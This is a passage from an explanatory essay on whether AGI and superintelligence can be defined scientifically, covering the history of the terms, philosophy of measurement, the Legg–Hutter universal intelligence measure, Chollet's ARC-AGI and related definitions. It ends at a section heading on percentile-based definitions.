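# Can AGI and Superintelligence Be Defined Scientifically?

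## What AGI and ASI mean, and what makes a definition scientific

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI whose abilities are about as broad as a person's. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), often just "superintelligence", is an AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all cognitive fields. A chess program that beats everybody at chess but can do nothing else is neither. AI companies use both terms to state their goals, and Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, writes that the term AGI has steered trillions of dollars in investment and increased fears of human displacement.

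These definitions are rough. Researchers and companies have proposed many that are more precise, but these conflict, and some critics hold that neither term has any scientific content. Judging that dispute requires some history, because the people who popularized the term AGI were not trying to name a measurable quantity. It also requires some philosophy of science, because people mean different things by a "scientific" definition.

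### Where the words came from

The ambition to build a machine with the full range of human abilities is as old as AI research, but the term "artificial general intelligence" is much newer. *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, an article in Science News, dates the term to the mid-twentieth century, but the people who made it popular know of no use before 1997. That year, Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about arms races. He wrote the paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, and he worried that self-replicating factories and advanced AI would each upset the balance between armed states.

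Gubrud's definition suits that worry. By advanced artificial general intelligence, he meant systems that rival or surpass the brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that could serve in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. The machines did not have to resemble brains or be conscious, as long as they could replace people in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle. He thought even a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass people from the start, because it would never tire and its owners could copy it without twenty years of schooling.

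The phrase spread from a separate coinage around 2002, which Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. He and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to powerful, broadly capable AI. Their working title was "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial, so he asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. He preferred the new name to "strong AI", the inventor Ray Kurzweil's term, partly because that term implies that everyone else's AI is weak and partly because philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds.

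*Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (Muehlhauser, 2013), an interview, shows how the name "AGI" helped bring researchers together. Goertzel and Bruce Klein held a first AGI workshop in Bethesda in 2006, and a regular conference series followed from 2008. At the workshop, Goertzel realised how many AI researchers had AGI projects but kept quiet about them to protect their reputations. (He told Musser that people took you for "a nutcase" if you talked about building thinking machines.) He deliberately kept the conferences neutral about method so that logicians, neuroscientists and builders of learning systems could all attend. It was easier to unite these groups under the name "AGI" without requiring them to accept a precise definition.

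Goertzel acknowledged that no real system will ever be totally general, since each will be better at some kinds of problem than at others. He also acknowledged that "intelligence" is poorly defined, and that Legg and Marcus Hutter had collected more than seventy definitions of it. He did like that the term "AGI" echoes the "g factor", the general factor that psychologists try to measure with IQ tests. Whether machines have anything like a g factor is a separate, empirical question.

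Companies then took over the term. OpenAI, later the maker of ChatGPT, put AGI at the centre of the Charter it issued in April 2018, which The Next Web reported on at the time in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018). As the companies' ambitions grew, the range of tasks AGI required narrowed while the required level of ability rose. According to Science News, AGI at first covered any task a person can do, including making coffee and repairing a car. When robotics lagged, many in the field limited it to tasks at a computer, and more recently to most of the economically valuable ones. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now use the term AGI mean what he would call ASI, or else mean something about consciousness or a soul.

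Level of ability and generality are independent, as Musser points out. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. When OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived or was close, two people could agree on what the new model could do and still disagree about the claim, because one took AGI to mean a broad machine and the other a machine better than any human expert.

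### Two definitions to keep in view

OpenAI's Charter gives what is probably the best-known definition of AGI: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company has not kept to this definition. Its later web page *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither work nor autonomy. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, uses "AGI", "truly general AI" and "superintelligence" within a few paragraphs without defining any of them.

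The standard reference for superintelligence is the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", from social skills and general wisdom to creativity in science. It could be a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it might or might not be conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects and they do worse than a single brain at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation. Bostrom later gave a similar definition, based on outperforming the best human minds across many general domains. Wilks (2019), a lecture by the AI researcher Yorick Wilks, points out that Bostrom conceded this later definition was vague.

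These two definitions place AGI and ASI on different scales, so ASI is not simply the next level above AGI, though people often speak as if it were. OpenAI compares machines with "humans", without specifying which, and counts only work that someone would pay for, while Bostrom compares them with the best people alive and counts nearly everything the mind does. A system could do most paid work better than most workers and still show no general wisdom. However much it improved at paid work, that alone would not make it superintelligent in Bostrom's sense.

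### Describing a thing and saying how to find it

Both definitions are descriptive and give the reader no way to decide whether a given machine qualifies. The Charter's version leaves key terms undefined, although its mention of economics can make it look more practical. "Humans" could mean average workers or trained specialists, "most" could refer to hours, wages or the number of distinct tasks, and "highly autonomous" could allow more or less supervision. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) argues that definitions of AGI in general read as descriptions but contain hidden parameters that largely determine whether a system qualifies.

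An operational definition states the procedure for deciding whether a machine qualifies. For the Charter's definition, one might take a government's list of occupations, draw typical tasks from each, weight them by total wages, and have judges compare the machine's work with that of qualified employees without knowing which is which. The machine is AGI if its work is judged better on tasks that make up more than half of the total weight. The same machine might fail if the tasks were weighted by hours worked instead, but other people could check the result under either rule.

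The physicist Percy Bridgman made the classic case for definitions of this kind in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927). Einstein had shown that physicists did not know what they meant by calling two distant events simultaneous until they said how they would find out. Bridgman concluded that any concept means no more than the set of operations used to apply it. He accepted the odd consequence that length measured with a ruler and length measured with light signals are strictly two concepts, even where the numbers coincide.

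The rule keeps empty talk out of science, but it has a serious drawback. If a concept means only the procedure used to measure it, the procedure can never be wrong. The psychologist Edwin Boring had already written in 1923 that intelligence is what the tests test. On that view, a critic who thinks a test rewards memorised answers cannot say that it mismeasures intelligence, only that he is interested in something else. A Bridgman-style definition of AGI as a certain score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) would be exact, but most people would still want to know why the score matters.

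Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's "Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (1955) gave psychologists a way to criticise tests. A construct, such as anxiety, is a property that researchers infer from test results because they can't observe it directly. No single test defines it, but a theory connects it with other things. For example, anxious people should score high on several different questionnaires, respond to threats in certain ways, and score lower after a treatment that works. A test has construct validity to the degree that its scores behave as the theory predicts. When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test, the theory or the design of the experiment, and researchers need more studies to find out which.

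Much of the argument over AI benchmarks is of this kind. The engineer François Chollet designed the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI to test whether a system can pick up a new skill from a few examples. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo suggested to Science News that they might only test whether a model can recognise images, since earlier language models had solved similar problems when researchers described the grids in words. People in such disputes accept the scores but disagree about what property they measure, and settling that takes further experiments.

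In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher of the Vienna Circle, used the name "explication" for replacing an inexact everyday concept with a more exact one. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to take its place, have exact rules of use, and be fruitful, which for an empirical concept means that it figures in many general laws. It should also be as simple as those three requirements allow. Zoologists broke with common usage when they stopped counting whales as fish, and they were right to, because far more general statements are true of all fish in the new sense.

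So if ordinary speakers would classify some machine differently, that is a weak objection to a proposed definition of AGI. A more serious objection is that little follows from a machine meeting the definition. Aguilera Briones takes this approach, asking what conditions a concept of AGI must satisfy to serve its purpose rather than what AGI "really" means. Those conditions depend on the purpose. A contract that gives one party new rights when AGI arrives needs a sharp threshold and an independent referee, while a theory of learning may need a quantity with no threshold.

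In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), Karl Popper argued that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observations. Einstein's theory of gravity, for example, implied that starlight bends near the Sun by a certain amount, and the eclipse measurements of 1919 could have contradicted it. Popper's criterion applies to theories, not to definitions, which rule out nothing, so the common remark that "AGI is unfalsifiable" is slightly off. But a claim that uses the word can be tested, such as the claim that a system trained with ten times today's computing power will do most paid work better than people. Even that claim becomes testable only when someone specifies the test procedure, so a vague definition of AGI makes theories about AGI vague too.

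### How temperature became a quantity

Scientists have used respectable concepts before they had an exact definition, a validated measure and a tested theory for them. Temperature is the best example. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, traces its history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

People first judged temperature by sensation. In the seventeenth century they had thermoscopes, glass tubes in which air or liquid rose and fell as the surroundings grew warmer or cooler. A thermoscope can rank temperatures but can't assign them meaningful numbers. A numerical scale needs fixed points, and the obvious candidate, boiling water, was unreliable. Jean-André De Luc found in the eighteenth century that carefully prepared water could grow much hotter than its usual boiling point without boiling. In 1777 a Royal Society committee that included De Luc recommended that instrument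 makers instead use the steam above the water, which had a far steadier temperature, though nobody at the time could fully explain why.

Temperatures between the fixed points were harder to measure. Thermometer makers marked water's freezing and boiling points on tubes of mercury or alcohol and divided the space between them into equal degrees, but when the mercury read 50, the alcohol read about 44. To find out which liquid expands evenly as temperature rises, one would have to plot each liquid's volume against the true temperature. That requires a thermometer one already trusts, so the problem seems circular.

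The French physicist Victor Regnault got around this problem in the 1840s without any theory of what heat is. He required only that thermometers of the same type give the same reading in the same bath, since otherwise they could not all be showing the real temperature. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass failed this test at high temperatures. Air thermometers gave nearly the same readings even when he varied the density of the air inside, so he kept those. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature through the work of an ideal heat engine, which made the definition independent of any particular substance. He and James Joule also measured how far real gases depart from the ideal. Physicists could then correct the air thermometers whose readings had helped to build the theory. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. One starts from a standard known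 to be imperfect and uses it to construct a better one that shows where the old standard went wrong.

Bridgman's rule doesn't fit the history of the thermometer well. If temperature had simply meant "what the mercury shows", nobody could have found fault with mercury thermometers. The history also doesn't support forbidding talk of AGI until a theory of intelligence exists, because people had usable thermometers well before they had a theory of heat. A defender of AGI research can fairly say that the field is at the stage of the thermoscope.

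The comparison with temperature has limits. People who touch two basins of water mostly agree on which is hotter, and early instruments mostly ranked things in the same order. We can't assume similar agreement about which machine is more intelligent, because one system may be better at mathematics and another at planning a week's errands. Good measurement also doesn't guarantee that the concept being measured will survive. Antoine Lavoisier and Pierre-Simon Laplace measured heat quite well by the amount of ice it melted, but many of their contemporaries thought that heat was caloric, a weightless fluid that does not exist.

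### Three complaints that people run together

Critics who call AGI and ASI unscientific usually mean that the terms have no agreed meaning, that nobody can measure what they refer to, or that no theory explains or predicts it. Often they mean all three. Most discussions combine such complaints, as Science News does when it reports limited agreement about what AGI means and "no clear way to measure it." But the complaints are independent, and evidence for one may have no bearing on another.

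People can disagree about a definition even when the measurements and theory behind it are sound. Followers of Descartes and of Leibniz argued for decades over whether the true measure of a moving body's "force" was mass times speed or mass times speed squared. Both quantities can be measured and obey exact laws, and the dispute was largely about which one should be called "force". Physicists now call the first momentum and half of the second kinetic energy.

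Showing that AGI has this problem requires evidence that competent people judge the same system differently because they apply different definitions. Aguilera Briones tried a version of this test on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim could be certified under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on psychological test profiles, efficiency in learning new skills, or place in a classification of capabilities. Under definitions based on economic effect, it could not be settled without data on whether machines replace workers. One author chose the definitions and did all the scoring, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise illustrates the disagreement better than it measures it. But the pattern is hard to attribute to missing facts about the machines, since the facts were the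 same under every definition.

Aguilera Briones suspects that no amount of new evidence will settle the disagreement, because "intelligence" is partly a term of praise, like "art" or "democracy", and people who value different abilities will keep applying it differently. That may well be true of the everyday word, but for technical purposes it would be enough for researchers to adopt a definition. Astronomers voted on a definition of "planet" in 2006, and AI researchers could in principle vote for the Charter's wording.

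Such a vote would not solve the measurement problem. A term can have a clear and agreed meaning, and even a good theory behind it, while no instrument can detect the thing it names. Wolfgang Pauli proposed the neutrino in 1930, and physicists knew what they were looking for long before Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected it in 1956. Finding out whether general intelligence in machines can be measured takes experiments much like Regnault's. They would check whether different tests that supposedly measure the same ability rank the same systems in the same order, whether a system's score holds up when the tester changes details that shouldn't matter, and whether scores predict how well the system does real work. David Rein, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, raised the last of these issues when he told Science News that passing a bar exam or a medical exam gives few guarantees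 of expert performance in messy real conditions.

Lacking a theory is a separate problem from lacking a definition or a test. In 1780 people agreed well enough on what temperature was and had decent instruments for measuring it, but they had no correct account of heat. AI could reach the same position, with an accepted definition and reliable tests but no theory that predicts when a machine will pass them or explains why skill at one task carries over to another. To meet Popper's standard, a theory of general intelligence would have to rule out some results in advance, and researchers would then have to look for those results and fail to find them. A curve fitted to past benchmark scores can predict new scores for a while without explaining them, and its success would be little evidence about whether the next kind of machine will follow it.

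Work that answers one complaint can leave the others unanswered. A benchmark company can publish scores to a tenth of a per cent without having a theory, and a theorist can have a theory but no measurements. Goertzel said that nobody has a totally clear idea of what intelligence means, except in "highly abstract mathematical contexts fairly divorced from real-world systems". The definitions in those contexts are exact, but they are difficult to apply to any machine that one could test.

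## Defining intelligence mathematically

Most definitions of AGI compare a machine with people. A few researchers have instead tried, with good reason, to define intelligence mathematically for any system. An IQ score ranks a person against others of about the same age, so it means little for a machine, which has no such peers, and a ranking among machines would change with every new release. Human tests also make assumptions that may be false of a computer. A psychologist who gives someone number series to solve assumes that the person isn't a bundle of separate programs for solving number series, but a machine might be. In the Turing test, where judges try to tell a computer from a person by typed conversation, a machine can fail because it performs too well, and Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that it has to fake typing errors and pretend to be slow at arithmetic.

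A definition of intelligence that doesn't refer to people could also rank two machines that both outperform every person, which a scale with human performance at the top cannot do. Legg and Hutter wanted their definition to be independent of people in the way that Kelvin's definition of temperature was independent of mercury.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and summarized them in one sentence: intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed each part of the sentence mathematically.

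The agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one example, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up. The reward is 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head, but a good agent would notice if they were biased and change its guess. The reward conveys the goal, much as treats do when someone trains a dog, so the agent need not understand any language. The definition treats the agent as a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of interaction, and it places no conditions on how the agent works internally.

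An agent's success in an environment μ (mu) is its expected total reward there, written V. Legg and Hutter cap the total reward in any environment at 1, which keeps V between 0 and 1. Their "wide range of environments" is all the computable ones, meaning every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. These include chess, the coin game and, as far as anyone knows, a very good approximation to the physical world.

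There are infinitely many such environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight and justify this with Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces the first four numbers, but then gives 58. Someone who answers 58 has made no logical mistake but would still lose the mark on an IQ test. Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward agents, on average, for preferring simple explanations, which it will do only if simple environments carry more weight.

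They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a thing. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a very short program can print it. A trillion random digits have a high K because no program much shorter than the string itself will do. Each extra bit of program halves an environment's weight, so the weight is 2 to the power of minus K. The universal intelligence of an agent π, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is then

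Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ.

The formula gives sensible results in easy cases. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low, because chess is only one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue is useless in the others. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher, since it can exploit simple patterns almost anywhere. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier and that no real computer could run, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience, weights each by simplicity, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward.

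Suppose only two environments exist, X with K = 3 and Y with K = 10, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. Agent A earns 0.9 in X and 0.1 in Y, while agent B earns 0.5 in X and 1.0 in Y. A scores about 0.113 and B about 0.063, so A is more intelligent by this measure. B has the higher average reward, but its perfect result in Y adds less than 0.001 to its score.

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so K is relative to a reference machine, an idealised computer that runs the programs. On another machine, the program for Y might be the short one. If the two K values swap, the weights swap too, and B wins easily.

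| Reference machine | Weight of X | Weight of Y | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (K is 3 for X, 10 for Y) | 0.125 | 0.001 | 0.113 | 0.063 |
| Second (K is 10 for X, 3 for Y) | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.013 | 0.125 |

### The choice of reference machine

For many uses of K, the choice of machine hardly matters. Any universal machine can simulate any other using a translator program, so switching machines changes K by at most the length of the translator, which is the same for every string. A few hundred bits are negligible for a string whose shortest program is a billion bits long. In the toy case, K changes by only seven bits, but each bit changes the weights by a factor of two, so they change by a factor of 128. Short programs contribute most of the sum, and a fixed change in K matters most for them.

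Legg and Hutter knew that a change of machine could reorder agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as one kept to simple machines, and they still listed objectivity among the definition's merits. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much worse it can get. (Hutter was a co-author of both papers, which is to his credit.)

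Leike and Hutter's simplest construction is an environment in which the agent's first action determines all its later rewards. One action leads to "heaven", with a reward of 1 forever, and another to "hell", with a reward of 0 forever. Some reference machine gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight and divides the rest among all the others. Every agent then scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending only on its first action. To give AIXI a low score, one works out its first action and makes that action lead to hell. AIXI then scores close to zero, while an agent that starts with a different action scores close to one. Leike and Hutter also proved that some reference machine gives any chosen computable agent, even one that does nothing, a score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

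AIXI also uses such weights in its reasoning, and they can ruin its performance in the same way. Leike and Hutter describe a "dogmatic" set of weights that makes AIXI almost certain that any departure from a fixed routine leads to hell. As long as the routine brings some reward, AIXI never tries anything else, so it never learns that hell isn't there. In a task that rewards each correctly predicted bit, it could forever follow a routine that gets only a third of the bits right, which is worse than random guessing.

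Leike and Hutter accept the objection that these machines are contrived, but nobody has found a rule that separates natural machines from contrived ones. Markus Müller looked for machines that others tend to imitate easily by treating imitation as a random process and asking where it settles in the long run, but he found that it does not settle. One could instead require short translators to and from some standard machine, but someone would have to choose the standard. The translators for a contrived machine can also be short. For a machine on which AIXI keeps to its routine whenever it expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward, about ten bits are enough in one direction, and the length in the other direction depends largely on how complicated the routine is.

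Leike and Hutter proved that no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. Wherever two agents behave differently, some computable environment rewards one and punishes the other from that point on. An agent that did meet this standard would rank higher under any weights, so the comparison would be the same for all machines.

Researchers could still agree on a reference machine by convention, as they agreed on the length of the metre. But changing the machine can reverse which of two agents is more intelligent, whereas changing the unit of length never reverses which of two rods is longer. The formula doesn't refer to people, but people have to choose the machine, and they have no better guide than their own sense of which environments are ordinary. Starting from different premises, *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) similarly concludes that no notion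 of AGI is independent of the distribution of tasks.

Some critics object to the weights themselves, whichever machine is used to define them. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Occam's razor is advice about what to believe when the evidence doesn't settle the question, and it doesn't obviously follow that success in an environment should count half as much because its description is one bit longer.

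### From the formula to a test

Even with an agreed machine, nobody could calculate an agent's exact score, because no program can compute K. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a second program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first whose K is more than a billion bits. The second program would be far shorter than a billion bits, yet it would print a string that no program of under a billion bits can print, so the first program can't exist. In practice, some short programs keep running, and no general method can tell whether they will eventually print the string. A researcher can therefore keep finding shorter programs but never be sure of having found the shortest.

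Legg and Hutter do not think this counts against their definition, which they compare with the definition of randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no regularity that would let anyone compress it. No finite set of tests can establish that. But if "random" meant passing a particular set of tests, somebody could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that passes them all. Legg and Hutter argue that it is better to define the ideal cleanly and improve the tests over time. This is a good reply to Bridgman, who would have had to accept the patterned sequence as random.

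The obvious way to approximate universal intelligence is to sample environments. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, generated random programs in a tiny programming language, which served as the reference machine. They treated each program as an environment, cut off those that ran too long, and averaged the agents' rewards. Short programs appear more often in such a sample, so the average gives them more weight without a separate weighting step.

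Hernández-Orallo had already built a test that people could take, the C-test of 1998. It consists of letter series such as "a, d, g, j", where the answer is m, and each series has a calculated complexity. Instead of K, he used a variant by Leonid Levin that also counts a program's running time and that a computer can calculate. Legg and Hutter praised the C-test as the only formal definition so far to have produced a usable test, but they objected that it is passive, since the subject only predicts and never acts.

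The Anytime Intelligence Test, which Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed in 2010, puts the subject back into an environment and also takes running time into account. It uses only environments in which the subject's actions continue to affect the outcome, which excludes those with a heaven or hell that the subject can't leave. It also balances rewards and penalties so that random behaviour averages zero. The test begins with easy environments and little time, then gets harder when the subject does well and easier when it does badly. The examiner can stop the test at any time. *An architecture for the evaluation of intelligent systems* (2011), a Spanish student project that implemented part of the system, describes the aim as producing a rough estimate quickly and a better one the longer the test runs, whether the subject is an ape, a person or a machine.

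These changes remove the worst of the rigged cases, but the test's designer still has to choose a language for describing environments. Early trials exposed another difficulty. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) compared AI algorithms with people. In *Comparing Humans and AI Agents* (2011), Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues compared people with Q-learning, a textbook method that keeps a running estimate of each action's value, and found little difference between the scores.

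The test puts people level with Q-learning, which seems wrong because people learn languages and build bridges and Q-learning doesn't. This objection uses people to check a definition that is meant to do without them, so Legg and Hutter could consistently accept the result. They had suggested themselves that people might not have much universal intelligence compared with some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for handling human senses. Few readers will want to accept that, and they have a reason not to. People trusted early thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with touch, and only later used them to correct it. This measure of intelligence doesn't yet agree well enough with ordinary judgement to be trusted over it.

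### Efficiency instead of skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet deliberately brings humans back into the definition of intelligence. He argues that no intelligence is general in an absolute sense, so one has to choose a range of tasks before measuring it, and that for AI the sensible range is roughly what people can handle. He disagrees with Legg and Hutter mainly about what to measure within that range.

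Universal intelligence measures only an agent's results. Legg and Hutter write that they "simply do not care" whether the agent uses a clever algorithm or looks up answers in an impossibly large table. Leike and Hutter note that an agent could score almost as well as AIXI by memorising what AIXI would do over a long enough period. Chollet thinks a measure of intelligence has to rule this out. In his view, skill at a known task shows little about intelligence, because a developer can produce it by building in knowledge of the task, as Deep Blue's programmers did, or by supplying more training data. He imagines a program that stores past situations and responds to a new one by repeating whatever worked in the most similar case. With enough data, it could play any video game superbly but would be no better at coping with anything new than when it started.

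His real-world example is OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, though only in a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found ways within days to beat it reliably.

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks. In his formula, each task contributes roughly the difficulty of generalising divided by the sum of prior knowledge and experience. Difficulty is the share of the solution that the training examples don't provide. Prior knowledge is how much of the solution the system had at the start, and experience is how much relevant information it took in while learning. Suppose a task has a difficulty of 0.8. A system that masters it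 with prior knowledge of 0.2 and experience of 0.2 scores 0.8 / (0.2 + 0.2) = 2. A system that needs prior knowledge of 0.3 and experience of 0.5 scores 1, even if both learn to do the task equally well.

Chollet's definition is an improvement for anyone who thinks that memorised answers shouldn't count. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) adopts it and points out that it makes generality a matter of degree, with no single point at which a machine becomes general. However, Chollet measures all three quantities by the lengths of shortest programs, so his formula is incomputable for the same reason as Legg and Hutter's, and it too depends on a reference machine. Applying it also requires an estimate of how much of a solution a system already contained, which for a person means estimating how much came from evolution and childhood.

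There is also a more basic objection to Chollet's definition. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) distinguishes the ability a system has built up from the rate at which it is adding more. A system that has stopped learning has a current learning efficiency of zero, but it would be strange to say that its intelligence is zero. A retired engineer who never learns another skill can still design a bridge. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions whether the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning but accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of it. That seems right, and it makes Chollet's definition a good account of one important ability among several that we ordinarily call intelligence.

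### What happened to ARC-AGI

Chollet published ARC, the puzzle set later known as ARC-AGI-1, in the same paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The design tries to hold each of his three quantities steady. The puzzles limit prior knowledge by relying only on things young children grasp, such as objects, counting, simple geometry and the idea of a goal. The solver gets about three examples as its experience with each puzzle. The final test keeps generalisation difficult by using hidden puzzles that neither the solver nor its developers have seen.

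Scores barely improved for years. The winner of a public contest in 2020 solved about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 5 per cent, though it had far more training than the language models of 2020. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 76 per cent, and 88 per cent with far more computing power. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 per cent at about fifty cents a puzzle, leaving almost no room for later systems to improve.

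Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The new test kept its predecessor's format but dropped puzzles that brute-force search could solve, and it required solvers to combine several rules or apply them differently depending on context. At least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts. The best AI systems at first scored in the low single figures, but less than a year later Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 85 per cent. The foundation has since moved on to ARC-AGI-3, which uses interactive games.

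ARC results partly support Chollet's theory, which made the testable prediction that more training data alone would not produce the ability to handle new problems. ARC scores stayed low for several years while language models grew enormously and did well on most other tests. Scores jumped with models that work on each puzzle at the time of the test, which is roughly the approach he had recommended. If ARC had measured memorised skill, scores would have risen earlier.

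The later scores are harder to interpret, because ARC-AGI results include only the share of puzzles solved and sometimes the cost. Chollet's formula divides by prior knowledge and experience, but nobody calculates these, and no outsider could for a large commercial model. There are signs that both had grown. OpenAI had included most of the public ARC puzzles in o3's training, and other teams generated hundreds of thousands of similar puzzles. When the ARC Prize Foundation examined Gemini 3 Deep Think, it found that the model's reasoning used ARC's own numbering of the colours, which the instructions had not mentioned. The numbering must have been in its training data. This shows that the format wasn't new to the model, though not that it had memorised the answers, which were hidden.

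The drop in scores between versions of the test is also evidence against treating them as measures of general ability. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 solved about half of ARC-AGI-1 but only about 3 per cent of ARC-AGI-2. Ordinary people averaged about 60 per cent on both, though the studies used different sets of puzzles. If the first score had measured how efficiently o3 learns new rules, the second should not have been so much lower, because the format was the same and the rules were only somewhat more complex.

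Aguilera Briones warns that a definition tied so closely to one class of puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles rather than intelligence. Hawkins (2025) raises the same worry in *Improving AGI Evaluation*, pointing out that researchers have repeatedly built tests from tasks that seem to demand intelligence in people, only for machines to pass them without the broader ability. When progress on ARC-style puzzles was still incremental, he suspected that they would follow the same pattern. He would rather test whether a system can do real work that could not have leaked into its training data. For example, researchers could train a model only on texts from before a certain date and see whether it can produce research that people published afterwards.

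ARC-AGI-1 seems to have detected a real change in late 2024, but high scores on either version are now weak evidence of efficient learning in general. A benchmark can start out as a fair sample of new problems and stop being one once thousands of engineers are working on it. ARC scores alone cannot show how much of the gain is general. To find out, researchers would have to study construct validity by checking whether the systems that improved most on ARC also learn unrelated new skills from fewer examples.

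### Adaptation under limits

Pei Wang, an AI researcher who builds a reasoning system called NARS, thinks AIXI is the wrong ideal because it has unlimited time and memory. In 1995 he defined intelligence as the ability to adapt to one's environment "with insufficient knowledge and resources". By "insufficient" he means that the system has fixed hardware, that new tasks can arrive at any moment and must be handled in time, and that a task may concern something the system is unprepared for. A program that sorts lists by a fixed procedure isn't intelligent in this sense, however fast it runs, and neither is AIXI, because it never has to decide what to ignore.

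Legg and Hutter quote Wang's definition and argue that its mention of resources is superfluous if every possible system has limits anyway. If someone could instead discover a vastly more powerful kind of computer, they consider the mention wrong, since it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a person just because its brain is smaller.

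Wang doesn't divide ability by brain size, so the rat example doesn't count against his definition. He claims that a shortage of resources creates the problem that intelligence solves. Someone with unlimited time can try everything, and much of what people admire in a clever doctor or mechanic is knowing what not to try. Whether an unlimited machine would count as intelligent is largely a matter of naming and has little practical importance, because nobody is going to build one. A practical drawback of Wang's definition is that it gives a condition for being intelligent but no score, so it can't by itself rank two systems that both adapt.

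Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, also defines intelligence as adaptation and describes AGI as an artificial scientist. He groups the ways of making systems more intelligent by what they maximise. One maximises resources, as with the growth of language models. Another maximises simplicity, and he places AIXI in this group. He adds a third, "w-maxing", in which the system prefers whichever rule constrains its behaviour least while still doing the job. This differs from Occam's razor because simplicity is a property of a rule's form, and so depends on the language used to write it, while Bennett's criterion concerns what the rule permits. His criterion is meant to address the same weakness that the heaven and hell environments exposed.

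The artificial scientist is an attractive standard because research involves choosing questions and designing experiments as well as finding answers, and because a real discovery can't have been in the training data. It also brings a human occupation back into the definition. A measure based on it would have to specify which discoveries count and how much human help the machine may have.

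## Defining AGI by comparison with people

The more common approach is to compare machines with people instead of using a mathematical definition. This makes testing easier, because people can take tests, but someone has to choose which people. The chosen group is called the reference class, and choosing a different one can reverse the result. For example, a program may read X-rays better than nearly every adult but worse than most radiologists.

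Comparing a machine with people also requires a unit of measurement. Researchers at Google DeepMind rank a machine by its percentile among people on a wide range of tasks. Psychometric definitions score it on the abilities that IQ tests cover. Economic definitions measure the paid work it could do or the money it could earn.

### Percentiles of skilled adults

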